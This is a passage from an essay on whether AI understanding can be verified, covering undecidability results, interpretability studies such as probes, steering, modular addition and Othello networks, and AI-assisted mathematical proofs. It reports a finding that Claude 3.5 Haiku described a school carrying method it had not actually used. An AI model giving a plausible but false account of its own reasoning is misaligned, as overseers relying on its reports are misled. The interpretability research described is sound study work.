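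We can't always expect to find a proof, though. Bédard shows that for any reliable set of axioms, there is a program that never finishes, but the axioms can't prove that it doesn't. If the axioms could always prove this, we could run any program while searching through all possible proofs, and eventually either the program would finish or we would find a proof that it never does. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The result, which is closely related to Gödel's theorem, means that for some equations the search will never end, but the axioms can't prove it.

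Engineers can avoid many of these cases because they choose which programs to write. If a programming language requires every loop's maximum number of repetitions to be set before the loop starts, every program in that language finishes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reports a similar proposal by Melo and colleagues (2025) to build AI only from machines that are certain to halt. A designer who had proved that U understands could also leave out the search.

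Gumbau Mezquita, who is mainly concerned with safety, objects that a general intelligence would keep modifying itself. No algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a property the system has now will survive its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they do can have a lasting certificate. But like Rice's theorem, this argument only rules out a method that works for every system. A designer might still be able to prove that one particular system will keep a property, perhaps because the system can rewrite its ideas but not the procedure that produces and criticises them.

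Another option is a checker that sometimes answers "unknown". It might try the first million combinations, then look for a simple reason why the equation has no solution, such as one side always being even and the other always odd, and answer "unknown" if neither step settles the question. It would never make a mistake, and mathematicians could keep improving it.

A checker that always answers "yes" or "no" will make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, we could add a list of corrections and get a perfect checker, which is impossible. Similarly, Baldan and colleagues prove that, for the process properties they study, a checker that always answers and accepts every program with the property must also accept infinitely many without it. These mistakes might still be tolerable if they rarely involved programs that people wanted to use.

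### Limits on time and memory

The undecidability theorems apply to computers with unlimited memory, which don't exist. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can be in only a finite number of states. If it receives no new input, a bigger computer could simulate it until it either halts or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable.

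This is not much help in practice, because one megabyte of memory, or 8 million bits, can be in about 10^2,400,000 different states. Gumbau Mezquita points out more generally that questions about a single finite system are decidable but can be far too hard to answer.

To find out whether the machine understands anything, we would also need a definition of understanding to apply to the record of the simulation. More importantly, simulating a program is a way of running it. If U understands things when it runs on its own, it presumably also understands them when another computer works through the same steps. We would then be producing the understanding in order to detect it, which is what Deutsch wanted to avoid.

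Sometimes a shortcut exists, as when the formula gives the loop's answer without doing 99 additions. But no shortcut works for every program. Suppose Predictor could always determine, within a thousand steps, whether a program would finish within a million steps. Contrary could run Predictor on Contrary's own code and still have enough steps left to do the opposite of what Predictor predicted.

A time limit on each answer doesn't make the problem decidable either, if the definition covers questions of every length. Suppose a program receives a number n and spends n steps searching for a solution to some equation. If it finds one, it returns 0. Otherwise it uses the formula to return the sum from 1 to n. This program always answers promptly, but it is correct for every n only if the equation has no solution. So no algorithm can pick out all the programs that are both prompt and correct.

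Even if Fox is right that intelligence depends on speed, the same trick shows that a definition is undecidable if it requires a program to give prompt and sensible explanations in answer to questions of every length. Such a definition is also strange, because nobody expects a person to answer a question a billion words long. If we set a maximum length for the questions and a time limit for the answers, we could in principle try every question, but that would mean running the program.

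### General intelligence with a budget

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) gives an unusually precise definition of general intelligence and claims to prove that no algorithm can certify that an agent meets it. Under this definition, an agent can be generally intelligent only relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing steps, memory and time.

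The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires it to have a high probability of reaching some threshold score on a randomly chosen task. For example, it might have to score at least 80% on at least 95% of tasks. It must also learn new tasks after limited practice, benefit from experience with other tasks, manage combinations of tasks and cope with small changes to them. The remaining axioms require it to pursue goals, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

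Whether an agent counts as an AGI depends on which tasks are chosen. If the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of the time, an agent that can't do one kind of task at all won't qualify when that kind makes up 6% of the total. Majumdar concludes that calling a system an AGI is meaningless without specifying the tasks.

The axioms don't mention explanations, so the definition is closest to the view that understanding is an ability. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can correctly certify every agent, because the axioms depend only on an agent's behaviour and only some agents satisfy them. An agent therefore couldn't have a procedure that reliably certified agents, including itself.

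The budget causes a problem for this proof. Two programs might give exactly the same answers, one in a second and the other in a thousand years. Only the fast one stays within the budget, so among all programs the property depends on process as well as behaviour, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Majumdar avoids this by considering only agents that stay within the budget. But Rice's theorem is about all programs, and its proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary program P. If P takes too long, the combined program exceeds the budget and isn't one of the agents Majumdar considers.

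The property even seems to be decidable if the agent's budget is fixed. Suppose an agent has a million steps in all, including any training, and receives its tasks as ordinary text. It can read at most a million characters and make at most a million random choices, so it has only finitely many possible behaviours. We could find out which one it has by simulating it on every text of that length, and each simulation would end within a million steps. We could then certify every agent correctly using a finite list that marks each possible behaviour "yes" or "no".

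Nobody could ever write this list, which would be much like Block's table of conversations. But a problem is undecidable only if no algorithm can solve it, however impractical, and this problem has one. Majumdar's theorem might be true if the budget could grow without limit as the tasks got longer, but that would need a different proof.

### What Deutsch thinks a proof could show

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, Deutsch expected that a theory would let us identify which algorithms can create explanations. He also denied that anyone can specify this ability the way they specify other attributes of programs. These claims are compatible if the theory describes how programs with this ability work without listing their outputs.

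In 2019 Deutsch seemed less hopeful about what a program's text can reveal. He wrote that an AGI's choices, like an ordinary AI's, would be hard to predict without running it. He added that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state, without running it, that a particular idea will never occur to it.

In 2012 he was asking whether a program can create explanations, and in 2019 he was discussing which ones it will create, so the later position is not a retreat. A mathematician can prove from the design of a universal computer that it can run any program, yet no algorithm can predict for every program whether the computer will finish running it. Similarly, a theory might show that a program is a universal explainer without showing whether it will ever have a particular idea about dark matter.

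Taken literally, the 2019 statement is too strong. If a program runs on a computer with a fixed amount of memory, we can prove that it will never have a thought that needs more memory than the computer has. Running the program wouldn't do much to show which ideas it will never have, since an idea that hasn't occurred to it in a century might still occur to it tomorrow. Deutsch probably meant that, apart from limits on speed and memory, nothing in an AGI's design should permanently prevent it from having an idea. That fits his claim that people and AGIs can understand anything that can be understood.

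Deutsch made his 2024 statement in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III*, a podcast interview. Brett Hall mentioned that somebody had quoted Deutsch as saying that Popper proves AI can't be superintelligent. Deutsch denied saying it and asked what anyone could have proved it from. He said nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it, because you can't prove something about a thing you can't define. He contrasted this with his own proof about universal computers, which starts from quantum theory.

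This agrees with what he wrote in 2012, when he called for a theory because nobody had one. It is harder to reconcile with his 2019 claim about what nobody can prove about an AGI, because that is also a claim about AGI, and by his 2024 standard he couldn't have proved it. He could reply that he was offering an argument and not a proof, and he did say in the interview that questions like these are a matter for argument.

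Deutsch's 2024 statement also needs qualifying. The argument about polynomial equations proves something about programs that understand, and it does so without a definition of understanding. It assumes only that some program understands, that a search for whole-number solutions doesn't, and that a program that understands would still do so if it started after a delay. Deutsch might call these assumptions the beginning of a theory, but his own argument from physics that some program can understand doesn't start from a definition either. A definition seems much more necessary for what he wanted in 2012, because it is hard to see how anyone could prove that a particular program understands without saying what understanding is.

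## What the inspection of trained neural networks has shown

Even if no algorithm can identify every program that understands, people can study programs one at a time. Trained neural networks are the obvious candidates today, but the programs themselves are very hard to read. A network consists mostly of weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good enough. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people decide how a network learns but not what it learns.

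Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate its output for a given input. But we can't see from a list of a hundred million multiplications whether the network adds numbers or looks up stored sums, just as we couldn't see from a list of every voltage in a cash register that it carries digits when it adds. Interpretability researchers look for a shorter description that shows which method the network uses.

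### How researchers recover an algorithm

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers find out what information these numbers contain by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts some fact about the input from the activations alone. They train it on many inputs for which they already know the fact, such as whether a sentence is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If a probe also works on new inputs, the activations contain the information.

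However, a probe can detect a different property from the one intended. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss a probe meant to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. The probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones, so it had probably detected a property that merely correlated with truth in the training sentences.

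A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers change the activations and watch the effect. They can switch off a group of units (ablation) or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). Beckmann and Queloz describe a pattern that researchers at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly affects what the model says, although the model would never reach such an extreme state by itself.

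The researchers found this pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. They need this tool because a layer represents many more patterns than it has units, so a single unit takes part in many patterns. The tool isn't entirely trustworthy. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 paper which found that sparse autoencoders can also produce interpretable patterns from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

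Circuit tracing connects such patterns into a sequence of steps. Researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components trained to give the same outputs with far fewer active units. They can then follow how the patterns influence one another as the model answers a particular prompt. The resulting explanation describes the replacement, and it applies to the original model only to the extent that the two work the same way.

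Nearly all of this work involves examining the network while it runs on examples, rather than reading its design, so it isn't what Deutsch asked for. But it does provide evidence about how the network produces its output, which Block and the functionalists said a conversation could not settle.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a very small, single-layer network to add on a 113-hour clock. They used some of the possible sums for training and the rest for testing.

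According to Beckmann and Queloz, the network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the answer wraps around. They also switched off either this mechanism or everything else at different stages of training. The mechanism had been forming while the network still seemed only to memorise, and test scores at that stage gave little sign of the new algorithm. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as the memorised answers faded.

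Other networks solve the same problem by a second method, which Zhong and colleagues described in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). A 12-hour clock can illustrate both methods. To add 9 and 5, the "clock" method turns by nine hours and then five more, ending at 2. The "pizza" method marks 9 and 5 on the rim and finds the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 7. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on the clock.

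The pizza method, unlike the clock method, has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 3 and 9, for example, is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently, so two numbers on opposite sides of one circle are usually closer together on another.

The clock and pizza methods also give different scores to possible answers. For a circle whose spacing is w, the clock method scores each candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains, the pizza method multiplies this score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Both methods choose the same answers, but a pizza network's margin of confidence depends on the difference between a and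 b. The two networks therefore behave alike only if we compare their answers and ignore their scores.

It is also debatable whether clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows down the answer, and only the correct answer fits every circle. The two kinds of network use the same algorithm at this level of detail, though they use different ones at a finer level.

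### The same picture from different networks

Kumar and colleagues give a more visible example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They studied small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the position of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site produced variations on them, over many generations. Kumar and colleagues then used the standard training method to get other networks to draw the same pictures.

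A Picbreeder network and a trained network draw skulls that look practically identical. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight may open the mouth or close one eye, while changes to the trained network tend to distort the skull without regard to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled.

You can't tell the two networks apart by having them draw the skull. The difference matters to someone who wants a related picture, such as a skull with its mouth open. Levesque's two books of sums differed in much the same way. Both gave the right totals, but only one was easy to extend. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have tangled internal representations, but evidence from networks that each draw one picture can't establish this.

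### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how a much larger network, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model uses several paths at once. As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the result, one path estimates that the total is around 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third gives 95 as the last two digits, so that together they favour 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1. They found no such procedure when they traced the model's computation. The model presumably learned the description from people's written explanations of addition, and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums.

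The model's answer was wrong about what the model had done, but it was a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95. On the ability view, giving a good explanation counts in the model's favour, and people are often mistaken about how their own minds work too. But we normally expect a pupil who can explain carrying to get sums right by carrying. In the model, the explanation and the calculation seem to depend on different mechanisms, so a good explanation is weaker evidence that its next calculation will be right than it would be from a pupil.

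### Orbits without Newton

Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses let astronomers predict their paths very accurately, and Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained why the paths have that shape. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned that law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

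They then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, a task that should be easy for anyone who knows Newton's law. The training used the true forces at 1% of the points. The network's predictions for the other points were poor.

To see what the network had learned instead, Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance, for one sample of solar systems and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) for another. Five samples produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses,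 positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law.

The test may have been unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path and so the network couldn't have inferred it from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including the true force at two moments from each test system in the training data. The masses within each system don't change, so the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance. They also tried systems of two bodies with more similar masses and again got a nonsensical law.

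This test examines what the network does with a small amount of new information, without looking inside it. It shows that what the network had learned about orbits helped little with forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, and argue that a network without an accurate map of positions can't work out distances, let alone forces.

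They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. A network that could use the last 100 positions encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while the reverse was true of a network that could use only the last two. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

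The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one. If understanding an orbit means grasping what produces it, the more accurate network had less of what understanding requires. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network like the Newtonian one would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but this remains speculation.

Liu and colleagues also gave the Newtonian network a good deal of help. They limited it to two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need no more. Every sun in their main simulation had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. The researchers relied on probes and didn't alter the encoded force to see whether the predictions changed. They acknowledge that researchers must know what to look for when they use probes. This seriously limits our ability to recognise Deutsch's kind of creativity.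 If a network contained a new explanation of dark matter, today's probes would miss it, just as nobody could have designed a probe for Newton's law before Newton.

### The Othello board

The best evidence that networks can build an inner model of their subject comes from Othello, a board game in which a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of the player's own. Captured discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network based on the early language model GPT-2 to continue such lists with legal moves, without ever showing it a board or telling it the rules.

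The network succeeded even in games that began with an opening Li and colleagues had left out of its training, about a quarter of all possible games. It therefore can't have been repeating memorised games. Li and colleagues also found that fairly complicated probes could read the state of each square from the activations, with error rates as low as 1.7%, but linear probes did badly. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work nearly perfectly if they classify pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

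Both teams also altered the encoded board by changing a disc's colour or erasing the disc. The network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides, because it shows that the encoded board helps determine the moves. Beckmann and Queloz report that Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar boards inside larger and more recent language models.

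According to Beckmann and Queloz, the Othello network also contains many narrow rules, such as one that updates certain squares only if the last move was A4 and the neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has progressed and favour the moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the network seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board.

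Vafa and colleagues tested Othello networks the same way they had tested the orbit network, by training them further on small sets of new questions whose answers depended only on the board. A network that had learned the game should treat two sequences of moves alike if they lead to the same position. On this measure, a network of the same type as Li's did no better than one that started from random weights. In another test, they trained a network to write out the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one, so the network had recovered about as much of the board as it needed to choose a legal move.

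These results are compatible because a network can use an encoded board to choose moves and still not use that encoding when it learns something else. A person who understood Othello would use the same picture of the board to answer any question about it, including new ones.

*Beyond World Models* (2025) argues that even a perfect inner model of this kind can fall short of understanding. It borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of toppling dominoes that tests whether 641 is prime. Suppose one domino never falls. Someone who tracked every domino could say that it stays up because the one before it did. That is true, but it leaves out the more illuminating explanation, that 641 is prime. A richer model might represent primality too, but tracking a board mostly means knowing what is true of it, and a model of the board doesn't automatically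 include the reasons that would turn this knowledge into understanding.

### What the mechanisms might amount to

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to illustrate their three kinds of understanding: the Golden Gate Bridge pattern for conceptual understanding, the Othello board for understanding the state of the world, and the rotation method for understanding a principle. They call the last of these "crystallized" because it took shape during training and then stopped changing. They treat the ability to find a new principle while solving a problem as a separate, "fluid" kind of understanding.

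Inspection has also shown that a sound mechanism doesn't always determine a model's answer. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but the models still tend to reject valid arguments when the premises are absurd, because other mechanisms that respond to what the sentences are about outweigh the correct one. A model can therefore have a sound method for a problem and still answer wrongly, and a right answer doesn't prove that it used such a method.

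Beckmann and Queloz have since made this the centre of their account. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann 2026), they compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next day's panel. Some jurors are experts and some count how often a name comes up, but the jury has to return a single verdict. A person who can explain a subject can usually also make predictions about it and spot mistakes, so we reasonably assume that one understanding lies behind all these abilities. Queloz and Beckmann think this assumption is unsafe for language models. On their revised account, a model understands something if it has sound circuits for it, if it reliably uses them when needed, and if those circuits control the output.

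Queloz and Beckmann disagree with critics who say that a language model merely multiplies matrices or matches patterns, and that talk of understanding adds nothing. They give the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. "Matrix multiplication" describes a brilliant diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well. If the doctor asks whether the model is responding to the causes of the disease or to superficial associations, she is asking whether it understands, in the usual sense of the word, even if she doesn't use that word.

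This is a good argument that we need some such distinction, but it doesn't show that we need the word "understanding" for it. Searle could accept every finding about circuits and still say that the doctor needs a reliable instrument, and that an instrument can be reliable for deep reasons without understanding anything.

Wu (2026) raises a different difficulty in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Suppose two systems have the same correct map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including ones its maker never thought of, so no such question can distinguish them. But when both receive reports about the connections between six other places, one system draws a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one.

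Wu applies this to the modular addition network. The rotation method works for sums the network has never seen, so the network can do more than repeat memorized answers. But that doesn't show that the finished network could work out a different operation from a few examples, because the training procedure that produced the method is not part of the finished network. Wu doesn't accuse Beckmann and Queloz of a mistake, since their distinction between crystallized and fluid understanding already allows for this. The point still matters because general understanding is a capacity to make new maps, and most of the mechanisms that researchers have taken apart are themselves maps.

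Friedman and Duede doubt that inspection alone can settle what is in a machine's mind. Philosophers distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Both states guide what a person says, and a probe that detects whether a model treats a statement as true would probably respond to both. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when the evidence or the stakes change. Similarly, on Queloz and Beckmann's revised account, a researcher can find a sound circuit by studying a few prompts, but must study many more to learn whether the model uses it reliably.

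### Learning about a network without sampling it

Some researchers have tried to establish such general facts from the weights instead of from examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied one-layer networks that pick the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is. But there are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the method quickly becomes infeasible for longer lists.

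Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. If the weights show, for example, that a larger number always gets much more of the network's attention than a smaller one, a proof can cover huge groups of lists at once. Such a proof guarantees that the network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the proof concerns a single network with a limited set of inputs.

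Researchers can also use the method to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how they turn an explanation of a network into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A faithful explanation leads to a shorter proof and a higher guarantee, while a bad one leads to a nearly worthless guarantee. This is an unusually objective test of whether somebody has understood a network.

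The main obstacle is that explanations are never quite complete. Each part of a trained network deviates slightly from the neat account, and a proof has to cover the worst case, in which all these small errors compound. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the network gets bigger. *Modular addition without black-boxes* reduces the unexplained part of the pizza networks, though these are still very small. Earlier researchers had only listed one layer's outputs for every input. The paper finds that this layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of strips.

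The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation in California, no longer demands certainty. Its goal, according to its *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, is to estimate facts about a network's outputs more accurately than one could by running the network on random inputs. The underlying conjecture, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*, is that a method that uses the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well.

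We can estimate a network's average output by running it on a thousand random inputs and averaging the results, but halving the error would take about four thousand inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that doesn't require running the network. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes the average, the spread and some finer features of the distribution. The paper reports that this gives better estimates than sampling for simple networks with very wide layers.

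In 2026 the Center held a competition on the same problem. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) describes an entry that carries such statistics through a network of 32 layers. Part of the method was itself learned through training, so it doesn't rest entirely on an understanding of how the layers work.

This is the closest anyone has come to studying a network in the way Deutsch wanted, but so far the Center's result applies only to untrained networks with random weights. Such networks have learned nothing, so they cannot understand a subject. The Center regards trained networks as the much harder next step. Even for those, an average output would reveal little about the process that produced it, because the loop, the formula and the stored list all have an average output of 1,717 for n from 1 to 100.

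## What the discoveries and failures of current AI systems show

Nobody can yet tell from a trained network's weights whether it has general understanding, so people judge AI systems mostly by what they produce. The most convincing evidence of understanding would be a good explanation of something nobody had explained before, since the system could not have copied it. In 2026 AI systems came close to this by solving famous open problems in mathematics. They also failed at some tasks in ways that few people with the same knowledge would.

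### A test that Deutsch accepted

In September 2025 the publisher Mathias Döpfner interviewed Sam Altman of OpenAI in public in Berlin and connected Deutsch live from Oxford, according to Telecomlive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to suppose that in a few years a model called GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum theory. GPT-8 could also tell the story of why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

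The answer alone would not have convinced Deutsch. The Decoder quotes him as saying that science is about "seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, criticizing and testing them", not about extracting theories from data. A theory by itself doesn't show whether the system did any of this. Someone else might have thought of it first, as in Deutsch's dark-matter example. The story would show where the theory came from and whether the system had chosen the problem or only followed an instruction.

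However, a system can give a plausible but false account of how it reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but it hadn't. People's accounts can be unreliable too. Textbooks often present the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887, which failed to detect the ether that light was supposed to travel through, as the result that led Einstein to special relativity. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the physicist Michael Nielsen said that Einstein was later unsure whether he had even known of the paper at the time, although there is a lot of evidence that he had. Einstein understood relativity even if he couldn't reliably remember how he had arrived at it.

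A record of the work would therefore be better evidence than the system's own account of it. AI systems often leave such a record, including their failed attempts and changes of plan, so GPT-8 might be easier to study in this respect than Einstein was.

An answer to Altman's test would also take much longer to check than a mathematical proof. Nielsen's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth orbits the sun. This implies that the stars should appear to shift during the year, but nobody measured the shift until 1838.

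### Seventeen million lines

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and an estimate based on Carl Friedrich Gauss's work gives about 78,627, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which is 1,000 for a million.

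On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that after he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish television channel that solving the problem was his dream.

Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute for that technique, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps. He also admits that he isn't yet an expert on Claude's parts of the argument,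 and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose had run to more than 250,000 pages. The day after he published it, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that Alpöge's files compile without errors, that the theorem they prove is exactly Mathlib's statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

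Only the first of these required people to understand any mathematics, and all they had to understand was the statement, which is short. Nobody had to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of the independent checks, in which a second program went through 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results and found no mistakes. A version with about 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November and also passed. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't explain most of the original's length.

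### Knowing that it is true

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet say why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

They do understand the proof's outline. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof first establishes that certain sums over the primes stay small over long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of the line would make these sums too large somewhere in those stretches, so there are none. A symmetry of the function pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

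The hard part is showing that the sums stay small. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide for human readers, with help from several AI models, but the guide reduces this step to thirteen further hypotheses and doesn't fully prove any of them. This is a bit like knowing that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 if each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, without knowing why the columns do.

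This may change quickly. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises interviews that the mathematician Daniel Litt gave before the proof. He distinguished proofs that people can't follow because nobody has explained them well from proofs too complicated to read in a lifetime. The 76,000-line version suggests that this proof is closer to the first kind. In International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Hector Pasten says that a correct proof that people understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics.

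In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, Claude's proof needed no new type of mathematics. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to the brute force with which Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. But Claude can't have tried every possible proof, so it must have had some way of recognising promising steps, which the finished proof doesn't show.

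In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) writes that mathematicians have always treated proofs as a proxy for their real goal, human understanding. The proxy worked because people rarely found a hard proof without understanding a good deal along the way. Sanderson wants universities to credit new explanations that make an argument feel natural, as they do new proofs.

Some philosophers think understanding is an ability, and Hills's list of what it involves includes both inferring a conclusion from reasons and explaining those reasons to someone else. The proof is excellent evidence that Claude can do the first, but much weaker evidence that it can do the second. Block and the functionalists would want to see how Claude found the argument, which the 17 million lines of Lean don't show because they contain only the result of the search. The proof doesn't affect Searle's position, but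 it is hard to reconcile with Penrose's expectation that a computer's lack of understanding would show in its behavior.

Deutsch could say that Claude met only half of Altman's test, because Alpöge chose the problem. But an earlier result gives some evidence that Claude can choose problems for itself. Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude failed but came back with a different theorem, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product of the request. The theorem raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line to 67.2%. Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work, according to Scientific American, and afterwards volunteered to write up what it had found. This is a little like a researcher giving up on one problem and noticing another, but the evidence is only slight because the new problem was already well known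 and very close to the old one.

### Inventing a training method

Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI systems because a program can check whether they have succeeded. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research is a useful comparison because it involves deciding what to try and interpreting noisy results.

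*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Researchers had recently published a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the paper on this method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would improve on a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to do next. Epoch then compared each model's improvement with the one in the published paper.

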